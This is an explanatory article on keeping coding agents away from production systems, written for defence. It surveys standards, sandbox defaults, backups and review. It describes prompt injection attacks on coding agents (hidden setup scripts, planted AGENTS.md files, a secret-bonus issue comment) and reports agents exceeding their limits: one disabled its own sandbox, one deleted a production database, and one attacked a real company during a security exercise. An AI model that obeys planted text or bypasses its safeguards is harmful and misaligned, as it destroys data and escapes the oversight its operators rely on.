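Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control and tests them. Each night, soon after Amazon makes its automatic backup, a program creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check that the data is readable. The program then stops the new database and deletes the previous day's, so he always has a recent copy that he knows will start.

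### A rule older than coding agents

This advice is older than coding agents. The American standards institute NIST publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of security controls for government systems and the companies that work with them. The current edition dates from 2020. One control, CM-4(1), requires an organization to analyze changes in a separate test environment before putting them into operation, and to look for intentional malice as well as flaws. Tenable's *Separate Test Environments* reproduces nearly the same requirement from an earlier edition.

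NIST allows the separation to be physical or logical, so a second set of machines isn't necessary. It requires that activity in the test environment not affect the live system, and that information from the live system not leak into the test environment by accident. PocketOS's staging environment failed the first requirement when an agent working on a staging task deleted the production database. The agent in Smith's anecdote violated the second when it copied customers' data into a test database.

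A related control, CM-2(6), specifies separately managed configurations for development and live operation. NIST explains that development needs flexibility while live systems need stability, and that separate configurations protect the live system from unexpected events during development and testing. Those events can include an agent's mistakes.

The main international standard is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), usually known as ISO/IEC 27001. Cloudaware's *8.31 Separation of development, test and production environments* quotes the standard's control on separation in full: "Development, testing and production environments shall be separated and secured." Companies commonly seek certification against this standard, so many of those now giving agents production credentials have presumably already promised an auditor that they would keep development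 and production separate.

According to ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, the 2022 guidance for the control covers the use of production data in tests, which the 2013 version did not. But it leaves out some of the older recommendations for development environments, including offsite backups and restrictions on transferring data. Both would be useful to a team with coding agents, and an offsite backup saved PocketOS.

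Other rulebooks are more specific. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, tells government agencies to keep at least three separate environments, for development, testing and production, and to do new development only in the development environment. Item *18.9* in CIS's widely used American list of security controls calls for organizations to identify which user accounts can reach production. A company doing this should also include its agents and every token they can read.

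Official advice about agents now applies the same principle. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with other agencies. They recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also say organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a stricter limit than most software companies follow. They warn that if agents' environments are poorly separated, an attacker who compromises one can move into others.

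Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says an agent is not ready for deployment if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Information Security Buzz reports that the NCSC wants companies to prioritize resilience and reversibility over efficiency until standards and security tools improve.

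The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorized actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access among the recommendations, and says formal guidance will replace the interim advice. DIGIT reports that the NCSC asks organizations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, and recognizes that some agents will work in production with little or no human involvement. An agent needs production access to restart failed servers at night, but not to fix bugs in the checkout page.

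### One command in a small shop

An invented example shows what each measure contributes. A small online shop keeps everything in one cloud account, including web servers, a database of customers and orders, product photos, nightly backups made at 2 a.m., and a test server with its own database. It takes 200 orders a day, spread evenly. The developer's laptop has an administrator's key for the account, and the test database is a copy of the live one. At 5 p.m. the developer's coding agent reads a hidden command to delete all cloud resources, much like the one in Amazon Q 1.84.0, and carries it out.

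The table adds one measure at a time and keeps the earlier ones. The last column covers a different hidden command, which tells the agent to copy data to the attacker.

| What the shop has added | What the delete command destroys | How the shop recovers | What a copy command could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything, including the backups | Reinstalls the site from its code and rebuilds some orders from payment records and emails | All customer data |
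| Backups in another account, with no key on the laptop | Everything except those backups | Restores the 2 a.m. copy and re-enters about 125 later orders | All customer data |
| Deletion protection and a forced delay for the live database and photos | Web servers and the test system | Reinstalls the servers, and undoes any deletion that got through | All customer data |
| A separate development account, with releases through a reviewed pipeline and the administrator's key revoked | The test server and test database | Runs the setup scripts again while the shop stays open | Customer data in the test database |
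| Invented test data | The same | The same | No customer data |
| Read-only production access for diagnosis | The same | The same | Whatever customer data that access can read |

In the first row, the shop may never recover its customer accounts or older orders unless its cloud provider has another copy, and that loss could end the business. With the backup account, the shop instead has to re-enter the orders from the fifteen hours between the backup and the attack. At 200 orders a day, that is 125 orders.

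Deletion protection is less effective than it appears in the table if the command is well written. The key on the laptop belongs to an administrator, so the agent could turn the protection off before deleting the database. The forced delay would still help unless the provider lets administrators skip it, in which case the shop would have to restore the 2 a.m. copy.

The separate account makes the largest difference, because the command no longer reaches anything that customers use. The pipeline belongs in the same row because without it, the developer would need a production key again at the next release and would probably leave it on the laptop.

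Invented test data gives strong protection against theft but none against deletion. Read-only access to production weakens that protection by exposing real data. The shop can limit the exposure by letting the agent see error logs and stock levels but not the customer table.

The developer may miss a credential, such as an old administrator's key in a forgotten script. If the agent finds that key, as the PocketOS agent found its token, the separate account no longer protects production, and the outcome depends on the deletion delay and the backups. If the script contains only the database password, a network rule that accepts connections only from the shop's own servers would stop the agent from using it on the laptop. A shop with time for only one measure this week should set up the backup account, since it limits the loss from a deletion whichever credential the agent finds.

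## Limiting what an agent can do inside development

Once the small shop has moved production to its own account, a hidden command on the developer's laptop can't delete customers' orders. But the laptop is still worth attacking because it holds the source code, login keys for other servers, and usually a token that can change the code on GitHub. In Hall and Engelbrecht's 0DIN demonstration, the attacker's shell could read such a token. A thief who has one may be able to reach production by getting altered code into a release.

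Development therefore needs its own limits. A useful standard from OpenAI's guidance for companies is that controls on an agent must still work when the agent is mistaken or misaligned. To meet that standard, limits must be enforced by the operating system, the network, or the server that issues a token, rather than depend on the model's judgment.

### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

An operating system checks every attempt to open a file or a connection against the permissions of the user's account. A sandbox adds stricter rules for one program and everything it starts. Claude Code and Codex both create their sandboxes with Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, and with bubblewrap on Linux.

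A sandbox checks a command while it runs, so a misleading name doesn't help the attacker. With 0DIN's harmless-looking setup command, the sandbox acts on the connection the script tries to open. Sandboxes can also save developers time. Once its sandbox is on, Claude Code by default runs sandboxed commands without asking, so developers have fewer prompts to click through.

A program in a container has its own view of the network and can access only the folders that somebody has put in the container. The container still shares the core of the operating system with the host computer. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so it takes more memory but is harder to break out of.

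For most teams, how much of the agent the boundary encloses matters more. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do Model Context Protocol servers and hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs automatically. Anthropic recommends putting all of them behind one boundary by running the whole Claude Code process in a container or in a separate sandbox program that Anthropic publishes.

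A container protects only what stays outside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if a user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's login. A developer who, for convenience, gives the container access to an entire home folder gets little protection from it. Giving the container access to the control channel of Docker, the most common container software, is worse, because a program that can use that channel effectively controls the host.

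Some agents can also leave their sandbox. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Cursor's sandbox blocked a command that Forever Security had hidden in a web page, but the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Claude Code deliberately allows commands to run outside its sandbox because some legitimate tools don't work inside it. If a command fails, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, and the user's settings determine whether a person, a classifier or nobody has to approve. Users can disable these retries, and should if they rely on the sandbox as a security boundary.

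### Where the agent can write

The most common file rule lets an agent write only in the project folder. This stops a hijacked agent from changing other projects, the scripts that run whenever the developer opens a terminal, or the list of keys that can log in to the computer.

The sandbox does not protect the project itself. An agent that followed the instruction in jqwik would delete tests inside the folder where it is supposed to work. The sandbox can make this easier. Anthropic says that when automatic approval is on, sandboxed commands that change files inside the boundary run without a prompt, even for users who have chosen to approve commands manually.

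Some files inside the project need stricter protection because they control the agent or run automatically later. An agent that can edit its own settings can remove its other limits. *The Summer of Johann* describes a flaw in Amp, another coding assistant, that let injected text make the agent edit the editor's settings file. That edit could give the agent new shell commands and servers.

Criminals also use settings files directly. Google Cloud describes one in Cursor's settings folder, inside a project posing as a coding challenge. When a developer opens the project, the editor reads the file, which leads to a download of code that runs in memory. The scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, missed it for several days, but an analyst at Mandiant, Google's security firm, confirmed that it was malicious. Such a file works without an agent obeying any command, so write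 protection helps only against files that arrive after the developer has checked the project.

Instruction files are harder to lock, because people and agents both have good reasons to update them. Codex makes the .git, .codex and .agents folders read-only, but OpenAI's list of protected paths omits AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's omits a project's CLAUDE.md. In NVIDIA's test, a malicious library planted an AGENTS.md file, and the attack worked even though Codex had no internet access during the task. It didn't need a connection because its result was altered code in a pull request.

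Vaughan (2026) also points out in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* that Codex keeps instructions planted in AGENTS.md when it shortens a long conversation, whereas a planted line in a test log may disappear.

A team can make its instruction files read-only for the agent and every program the agent runs, and accept changes only through a reviewed pull request. The protection has to cover files that do not exist yet, since NVIDIA's library created a new one. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox puts an empty read-only file at each missing settings path while a command runs. OpenAI says Codex protects .codex and .agents when they exist as folders, but it is unclear whether a command could create either folder if it were missing.

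### Where the agent can connect

The sandbox blocks all direct network access by the agent and leaves one route, through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of each requested site against a list.

This restriction would have stopped the 0DIN attack. The setup script sent a DNS lookup directly to a public server and then opened a connection to the attacker's machine, and Claude Code's sandbox would have blocked both. The script reported that the environment was ready whether or not the lookup had worked, so the agent would probably have seen no error and had no reason to retry outside the sandbox. The restriction also makes a forgotten database password less dangerous, because most database programs ignore the proxy and can't connect from inside the sandbox.

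File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with free access to the network can send out the developer's login keys, while an agent with free access to files can alter another program on the computer and use that program's connections.

The list of allowed sites is often the weak point. In 2025 the list that OpenAI suggested for Codex on the web included azure.net, although anyone can rent a server whose address ends in cloudapp.azure.net. Most agents need GitHub, and Guan got stolen credentials out of GitHub's own agent through an ordinary pull request. An agent that installs dependencies usually needs npm, and function-color, the malicious package in the Downloads-folder attack, was on npm.

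A program can also disguise its destination. Claude Code's proxy normally allows or blocks a connection based on the domain name the program supplies, without decrypting the traffic. Anthropic warns that a program could use domain fronting, in which it names a permitted site but reaches a different one behind the same provider.

### Tokens that the agent never holds

Developers often keep tokens in environment variables, where every program the agent starts can read them. It is safer to keep the token outside the sandbox and have a proxy add it to outgoing requests, as GitHub's Agentic Workflows do in pipelines.

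Claude Code offers a version of this for laptops, which Anthropic calls masking. Commands see a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real token on requests to sites the user has chosen, so a thief who copies the placeholder gets nothing usable. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this. The user has to list each token, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide. For a token inside a larger file, the user can supply a pattern that locates it. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the real file readable by default.

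Masking prevents theft of a token, but a hijacked agent can still use it. The agent can send a deletion request to a permitted site, and the proxy will add the token as usual. PocketOS would still have lost its volume if its agent had been allowed to contact Railway through such a proxy, because the token permitted the deletion. The token's permissions therefore have to be narrow.

GitHub's cloud agent, for example, can push code only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. Automated workflows don't run on that code until a person with write access starts them, and the person who requested the work can't approve the resulting pull request.

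Short lifetimes help when tokens leak. Somebody used Cline's npm token eight days after the company thought it had revoked it, and a token that expired after an hour would have been useless by then. But an automated attack can use a token within seconds, so narrow permissions are still necessary.

### Environments that the team throws away

A disposable environment is a container or virtual machine that a team creates for one task and deletes afterward. The agent works on a copy of the repository and submits its changes as a pull request. If the agent deletes every test, the team loses only the work from that task. Deleting the environment also removes any back door an attacker installed in it.

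Deleting the environment doesn't recover stolen data, though, or remove harmful code from the pull request. Anything the team chooses to keep also remains. OpenAI's example container for Codex preserves the command history and Codex's configuration between sessions, presumably so that developers don't have to set everything up again. If an attacker added an entry to that configuration, it would be preserved too.

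The cloud version of Codex goes further by separating setup from the agent's work. The setup phase installs dependencies with network access and any secrets the project needs. OpenAI's servers then remove the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. An agent that follows a hidden command in the code therefore has no access to the setup secrets or, by default, the network. But a malicious dependency can run its own code during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available.

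### What three products do by default

The table is based on Anthropic's documentation dated 21 October 2026, OpenAI's dated 7 June 2026, and GitHub's dated 25 August 2026. Vendors change these settings often.

| | Claude Code | Codex on a developer's computer | GitHub's cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | None until the user turns the sandbox on | Operating-system sandbox | Temporary GitHub machine with a firewall |
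| Where commands can write | With the sandbox on, the project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders | The temporary machine |
| What commands can read | The whole computer, including credential files | Files outside the project too, unless the user denies access | The temporary machine |
| Where commands can connect | With the sandbox on, nowhere until someone approves a site | Nowhere without approval | GitHub and a list of package sources |
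| Main gaps | File tools, web tools, Model Context Protocol servers, hooks | Model Context Protocol servers | Model Context Protocol servers, setup steps |

Claude Code's sandbox is the easiest to go without by accident. It doesn't run on Windows unless the user installs a Linux environment, and if it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. A company can require the sandbox and make Claude Code exit when it is missing. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could also allow retrying commands outside the sandbox after the user had disabled this, so a stranger's repository could weaken the user's protection.

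The largest gap left once the sandbox is on is that commands can still read files outside the project. A hijacked command can open the developer's login keys. It can't send them to an unapproved site, but it could write them into the project's code, as in Ghostcommit. Users can close the gap with rules that deny access to particular files or to everything outside the project.

Codex has the stricter defaults, but turning on network access for commands removes much of their benefit, because that access is unrestricted unless a separate filter is also on. OpenAI offers profiles that make chosen files, such as local secrets, unreadable. OpenAI says that in its own use of Codex it permits only the two sandboxed modes, not the one with full access.

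GitHub's firewall covers only processes that its agent starts through the shell, and GitHub says that sophisticated attacks may get past it. Since April 2026, an organization's administrators have been able to control the firewall for all their repositories, but the default still lets each repository decide, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). When the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. This helps reviewers, because an unexplained connection may be the only visible sign of an attack.

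### Why a list of permitted commands is weak

Many teams also give the agent a list of commands it may run without asking. This reduces interruptions, but a command's name gives little indication of what the command will do. An agent allowed to run the project's tests can run whatever code the test files contain. Anthropic similarly warns that if users exempt a script inside the project from the sandbox, Claude can rewrite the script and then run it with the developer's full access.

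Commands that are harmless on their own can also do harm together. One command may save a setting that names a helper program, and a later command may read the setting and start the program. Checking commands against an allowlist one at a time would let both through.

*MOSAIC* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used published records of security flaws to build 101 such combinations of two to four steps, and hid each in a normal development task. Across five coding agents, each running five different models, the combinations worked in 96.59% of 2,525 trials. They contained no hostile text, which the agents had become good at rejecting. Explicit instructions with the same goals succeeded in at most 2.18% of trials on Claude Code.

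Five added defenses helped little. The best, a model that checked whether each action served the user's task, still let 82.57% of the attacks through. A policy that denied network access and writes outside the project made no difference. That result may not apply to an operating-system sandbox, because the policy inspected the agent's requests to its tools, while a sandbox restricts the programs those requests start. The trials also counted an attack as successful once a harmless marker showed that it had worked. For many combinations, the marker showed only that the attacker's code had run, and code inside a good sandbox may not be able to reach anything worth stealing.

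The experiment is less reassuring about sandboxes than that argument suggests. Each agent ran with its default configuration, and Codex, which normally has a sandbox, did about as badly as the others. Its sandbox may not have been working, since OpenAI says it can fail inside containers. Wu and colleagues did not test sandboxes separately. They also used older or cheaper models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models might notice more of the hidden commands. They recommend running agents in short-lived environments with few privileges and treating settings that come with a project as untrusted.

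### Two design rules

A team that can't apply every limit needs to know which combinations of access are most dangerous. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the untrusted content delivers the command, the private data is the target, and the outside connection lets the attacker receive it.

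Willison doesn't think it is realistic to keep untrusted content away from tools like these. The remaining options for a coding agent are to remove the secrets it can reach or block its outside connections. Removing the secrets is safer, because an attack like Ghostcommit needs no outside connection while the agent works.

The trifecta describes theft and has little to say about destruction. Meta's Rule of Two covers both. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from an assistant that reads and answers a user's email. The rule applies until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. In the wording that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces, an agent may have no more than two of these properties within a session:

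- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, says the rule generalizes the trifecta. "Change state" is the important addition because it includes deleting a file. A coding agent that can edit code has property C, and it can rarely avoid A. It can give up B by working without production access, real customer data or powerful tokens.

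That advice is good but hard to follow strictly. A company's unpublished source code is private data, so an ordinary coding agent that installs outside libraries while working on that code already has all three properties. The rule also applies to only one session at a time, so it may not prevent an attack that carries over to another. An agent might read a stranger's issue in a session without secrets and save a note or an instruction file that a later session with secrets might follow.

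An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. One that obeyed jqwik's order would need only A and C, because it would read a library's output and delete files without touching a sensitive system. Meta's diagram nevertheless labels every combination of two "Safe", although the text says only that the rule avoids the "highest impact consequences" of an injection. Losing tests that the team can restore is not one of those consequences, but a developer who hasn't saved a copy for a week could lose that week's work.

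### Three attacks against the limits

The table below assumes that the agent obeys the planted text and can't switch the limit off. The Downloads-folder attack shows why the second assumption matters. According to Mynavi News, the settings file that Codex changed was in the user's home directory, outside the Downloads folder. Codex's documented defaults require approval for writing there and for downloading a package, yet the attack usually worked. The accounts of the tests don't include Codex's sandbox settings, but Forever's Gal Weizman told Help Net Security that agents had bypassed their own safeguards in those tests without asking permission.

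The Claude Code version needs a different limit. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* relays advice to check a project's .claude/settings.json for unfamiliar addresses. That file is in the agent's working folder, so confining writes to that folder doesn't protect it. Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from changing the file, but the agent's editing tool runs outside the sandbox and depends on separate permission rules. Once the file is changed, Claude Code sends the login token in its own traffic, which the sandbox doesn't filter. Making the planted CLAUDE.md read-only would not have helped either, because it was already there when the agent started.

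None of the limits prevents the jqwik deletion, so recovery depends on having another copy. Codex protects the .git folder, which holds the project's saved history, so sandboxed commands couldn't delete the committed copies of the tests. Claude Code protects only parts of that folder, so its users should also keep a copy on a server where the agent can't delete it.

| Limit | jqwik: delete tests and code | 0DIN: open a shell for the attacker | Downloads folder, Codex: change settings and install a package | Downloads folder, Claude Code: redirect traffic and take the login token |
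|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container or virtual machine with only the project inside | No | No, but the attacker sees only what is inside | Yes, unless the agent downloads the planted file itself | Yes, unless the agent downloads the planted file itself |
| Writes confined to the project | No | No, but blocks back doors elsewhere on the computer | Stops the settings change, not the package | No |
| Connections confined to a list | No | Yes | Stops the package only if npm is not on the list | Only if the list covers the agent's own traffic |
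| Narrow, short-lived tokens held outside | No | No, but leaves fewer secrets to steal | No, but leaves the package fewer secrets to steal | Only if the agent's own login is also outside |
| Write-protected settings files | No | No | Stops the settings change, not the package | Yes, if the protection covers the editing tool |
| Disposable environment | No, but the team loses only that task's work | No, but removes any back door afterward | No, but removes both changes if no configuration is kept | No, and the stolen token still works |

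## What separation does not stop, and what it costs

Keeping an agent out of production does not stop harmful code that the team itself later releases.

### Altered code

Kings_Herald is a small game bot on the chat service Discord. When a player asks for a new feature, the bot files the request as a GitHub issue, and the bot's owner has a coding agent build the feature. One attack in Nakibly and Babo's census was a hidden comment in an issue dated 10 September 2026, with instructions to secretly award the requester a million points. The comment described the award as "a surprise" and suggested encoding the requester's name in the code.

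The attacker needed only an agent that treats a player's request as a specification, not a stolen password or a software flaw. Even if the owner had locked the agent in a container with no credentials, any bonus it built would have reached the live game with the next release. Nakibly and Babo do not report whether the agent built the bonus. None of the five models in their replay followed the instruction, but they judged only each model's first response. An agent asked for a new feature usually starts by reading the existing code, so a model might still have followed the instruction later. The points are harmless, but in an online shop the same trick could produce a discount code that only the attacker knows.

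### How much an AI reviewer catches

A reviewer who reads the change before release could stop this, but the reviewer is increasingly another AI agent. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three such agents in *CyberDual*. They had six AI models hide an exploitable memory bug in maintenance work on 14 open-source libraries and write a program that triggers it. The reviewing agents then received the code without that program and could repair whatever they found. The researchers scored each review by running the program again on the resulting code. Claude Code caught 85% of the 1,088 working attacks when running Claude Sonnet 5 and 88% when running Claude Opus 4.8. Codex running GPT-6-Sol caught 91%.

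The reviewers did much worse on long histories. When the attacker made a single change from a task description, the reviewers missed at most 2.3% of the attacks. When the attacker worked the bug into a stretch of 50 to 199 real changes, they missed between 17% and 24%. The tasks also differed between the two settings, so the researchers showed Sonnet 5 the same 143 attacks in two ways. It caught 90% when it saw only the edited changes and those that depended on them, and 80% when it saw the whole stretch. This is a good reason to ask agents for small pull requests.

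Another company's model makes a useful second reviewer. GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, and only 28 of the 1,088 attacks got past all three reviewers. The experiment did not measure how often reviewers reject harmless changes, so the number of false alarms a second reviewer would add is unknown. Reviewers also did better when they tested the code with their own inputs. Sonnet 5 wrote no such input in 60% of the reviews where it missed an attack, compared with 27% of those where it caught one. Passing the project's existing tests was weak evidence that a change was safe.

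These figures cover memory bugs, which a program can confirm by triggering a crash. A secret bonus for one player doesn't cause a crash, so the reviewer has to notice that nobody authorized it. Showing the reviewing agent only the visible part of the request would help, because an agent that also reads the hidden comment may assume the requester was entitled to ask for the bonus.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers. But it concedes that a model may miss the same weaknesses when reviewing code as when writing it, and that an attacker can plant instructions for the reviewer in the code. It proposes requiring several independent agents to agree. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that a misleading description of a change can get known flaws past AI reviewers. An AI reviewer is still far better than no reviewer, and most of the merged pull requests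 in the ASSET group's sample had no reviewer. For code that handles money, logins or the release process, a person should also approve the change.

The person who reviews an agent's code should not be the one who directed the agent. SLSA, an industry standard for protecting software from source code to release, warns that someone who controls both a personal account and a robot account that can write or review code can supply both halves of a two-party review. It suggests barring robots from contributing and reviewing, or requiring more human reviewers. SLSA (2025) calls two-party review itself controversial in its own community, which had earlier put off including it for lack of agreement. A project with only one developer can't comply.

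### Signed builds and staged release

A signed build comes with a cryptographic record of the source code and build process that produced it. SLSA describes the purpose as ensuring that software comes from the correct source and that nobody has modified it since. If users' machines check the record, a thief with only a publishing token can't pass off a different program as the official release.

Signed builds could also have helped in 2024, when an attacker who had made honest contributions for years put a back door into xz Utils, a set of compression tools. According to Yang and colleagues, a build script found only in the packaged release activated the back door, so a package built directly from the public source would not have included that script. But a signature shows only where code came from, so a correctly signed release of Kings_Herald would still contain a million-point bonus.

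In a staged release, a team gives a new version to a small share of users and watches for problems before releasing it to everyone. This can expose behavior that doesn't appear in test builds, such as the planted code in Amazon Q, which was activated only in production builds. The xz back door had reached prerelease versions of major Linux distributions when an engineer investigating slow logins found it by chance. But a back door that does nothing until the attacker uses it may cause no slowdown or errors. In that case, a staged release gives the team more time but no clue about where to look.

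### Theft

Source code and development tokens are worth stealing even if they give no access to production. A thief can search the code for weaknesses to use against the live service, or sell it to a competitor. A stolen key for an AI service lets the thief use it at the victim's expense.

Theft was the most common aim of the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census, and it also appears in agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious, 44% told agents to send data out, though this figure doesn't show how common suspicious skills are.

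A team can't hide source code from an agent that has to edit it, so protection against theft depends on the limits set inside the development environment. Keeping passwords out of the code also helps, because a thief then can't use a stolen copy to log in to anything. If the team suspects that a token was stolen, it should revoke the token and then try to use it to check that it no longer works. Cline deleted the wrong token, and this test would have revealed the mistake.

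### Separation in name only

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to software that analyzes historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told the agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went smoothly, but the eleventh needed a fresh test copy, so the agent had to delete the old one.

The old copy held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look normal but lead to a folder somewhere else, in this case to the live files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the project's own script could not refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote a cleanup script. The cleanup script had a safeguard against following links, but Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that it was for symbolic links, which are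 different from junctions. TechRadar says instead that the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders below them. In 103 seconds the script deleted 55,550 files, 48,218 of them live. It also destroyed the project's saved history, and the developer had not been keeping a proper copy on GitHub.

The story comes from the developer's own Reddit post, which has since been deleted. No attacker was involved, though a hidden command to "clear out the old test copy" could have had the same result. Only convention separates a copy from the original when both are on the same disk and under the same user account. If the agent's account had lacked permission to change the live files, Windows would have blocked the deletion. A virtual machine containing only the test copy would also have protected them, because the junctions would have had no live files to point to.

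Specialists can also be wrong about whether an environment is isolated. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target as a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that anything it could reach from the exercise network under the right name was part of the exercise. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment.

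### Testing a boundary by trying to cross it

To find such gaps, a company has to attack the boundary before somebody else does. The payment-card industry already requires this of companies that process card data for others. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025), providers that separate card data from their other networks must try to break through that boundary at least every six months, and again after any change to it. The tester may be an employee but must be organizationally independent.

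A small team can start with a few ordinary commands, run under the same account and in the same environment as the agent.

| Test | Result the team wants | What a different result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the production database with every credential the agent can read | The database refuses each one | A forgotten password still works |
| Ask the cloud provider to list production resources, using each token | The provider refuses | The token allows more than its name suggests |
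| Change a harmless marker file outside the project | The operating system refuses | The sandbox is off or too wide |
| List every link in the test copy and where it leads | All of them stay inside the copy | Part of the "copy" is live |
| Contact an unapproved address through a web request and a DNS lookup | Both fail | Data has a way out |

The team should run these commands itself before asking the agent to try them. An agent may decline to attack a database, and its refusal doesn't show whether the attack would have worked. Afterward, an agent can look for routes that nobody thought of. Anthropic asks its outside testers to have the model examine the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person watches closely, and the test runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic also wants testers to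 verify the isolation before every evaluation, because settings may have changed since the last one.

The test must not be able to destroy anything valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clear up temporary files left behind by agents. Claude tested whether the script would recognize the home directory as dangerous to delete, and it did. But the test's cleanup step reused the variable that pointed to the home directory and deleted that directory. Guillemot recovered most of the data from other sources. A marker file or an invented database row would have tested the safeguard just as well.

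### What separation costs

Some faults appear only with real data. An invented customer list may contain no surname with an apostrophe, and a test database with 50 orders won't reveal a query that becomes slow at five million. Masking real data can remove the detail that causes the fault, for instance by replacing O'Brien with Smith. Someone with production access then has to find the record, disguise the customer while keeping the apostrophe, and add the result to the test data. This is safe and gives the team a permanent test, but it takes time that the agent was supposed to save.

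For a small team, a second environment takes more attention than money. Somebody has to make each configuration change twice, refresh the test data and keep the build pipeline working. If nobody does, the two environments stop matching. A change that works in development then fails in production, and the quickest way to repair it is to give the agent access to production. Hosting services can take over much of this work, as Replit now does by giving each app separate databases. Teams that run their own servers have to make time for it themselves.

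Outages are the hardest case, because preparing a safe copy leaves customers without the service for longer. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) describes a simulated outage in which an AI agent helps engineers investigate, repair the service and write up the incident. The aim is to restore service sooner, with a person supervising throughout. A simulation can't show how much time this saves, but an agent can plainly read logs from dozens of systems at once faster than a tired engineer can.

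### The case for limited production access

Google's reliability engineers, who keep its live services running, make the most developed case for agents in production. They argue that AI has increased the amount of new code so much that people can't review and repair it all. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, sets strict conditions on agents' access to production and warns that, because agents act so quickly, they can cause larger failures that spread faster than those a person causes.

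Google gives an agent its own identity instead of letting it use a developer's standing credentials. The agent gets access only when a task needs it, and only with the necessary permissions. Tools that agents use must offer a dry run, which predicts the effect of an action without carrying it out. Rate limits and automatic cutoffs stop an agent from repeating a mistake at high speed, and people must be able to interrupt it.

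The most important condition Papapanagiotou and colleagues set is that no production tool can take down the whole service by itself, whoever calls it. For example, to take a group of servers out of use, an agent has to send a request to a separate control system instead of running a script. That system checks that the remaining servers have enough capacity and limits such requests across the whole service.

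Agents also gain autonomy in stages. At first an agent only investigates, and a person makes the repair. Next, the agent can act after a person approves its plan. Later it may act alone in well-defined situations. Google tests its agents every night on recent real incidents and counts a proposed repair as correct only if the details match exactly, including the version of the program to restore.

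These conditions protect fairly well against hidden commands. An agent that investigates outages reads error logs and customer complaints, both of which can contain text written by strangers. A hijacked agent could still ask to shut down servers, but the control system would refuse if too few would be left running, regardless of what the agent had read. The conditions protect less against theft, because an agent that is allowed to read customer records can leak them without changing anything.

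Few companies have the staff to build all this. A small team can apply the central idea with two or three narrow commands, such as one that restarts the web server and one that returns to the previous release. The agent can run those commands but has no shell on the server and no database password. It could still interrupt service by restarting the server at a bad moment, but the team can recover from that in minutes.

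### Whether agents change the risk

Many developers see all this as ordinary good engineering practice. Most replies to the developer who lost 48,218 files told him he should have kept a copy on GitHub. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with server access reportedly deleted a finished season of a competition show. The backup had failed too, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The Swedish broadcaster, TV4, investigated and took a similar view in October 2026, blaming "the human factor", not AI.

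The critics are right that separate accounts, narrow permissions and tested backups all predate coding agents. Any of several old precautions would have saved those files, which a careless employee or a faulty script could also have deleted.

But teams have long avoided the consequences of poor security practices because people work slowly and seldom look for weaknesses. Someone deleting live folders by hand might notice an unfamiliar name and stop, whereas the cleanup script finished in under two minutes. A forgotten production token can sit in an old file for years because no employee has a reason to search for it, but PocketOS's agent searched for one during a routine task. An employee who reads a bug report is unlikely to follow an order hidden in it, but an agent might.

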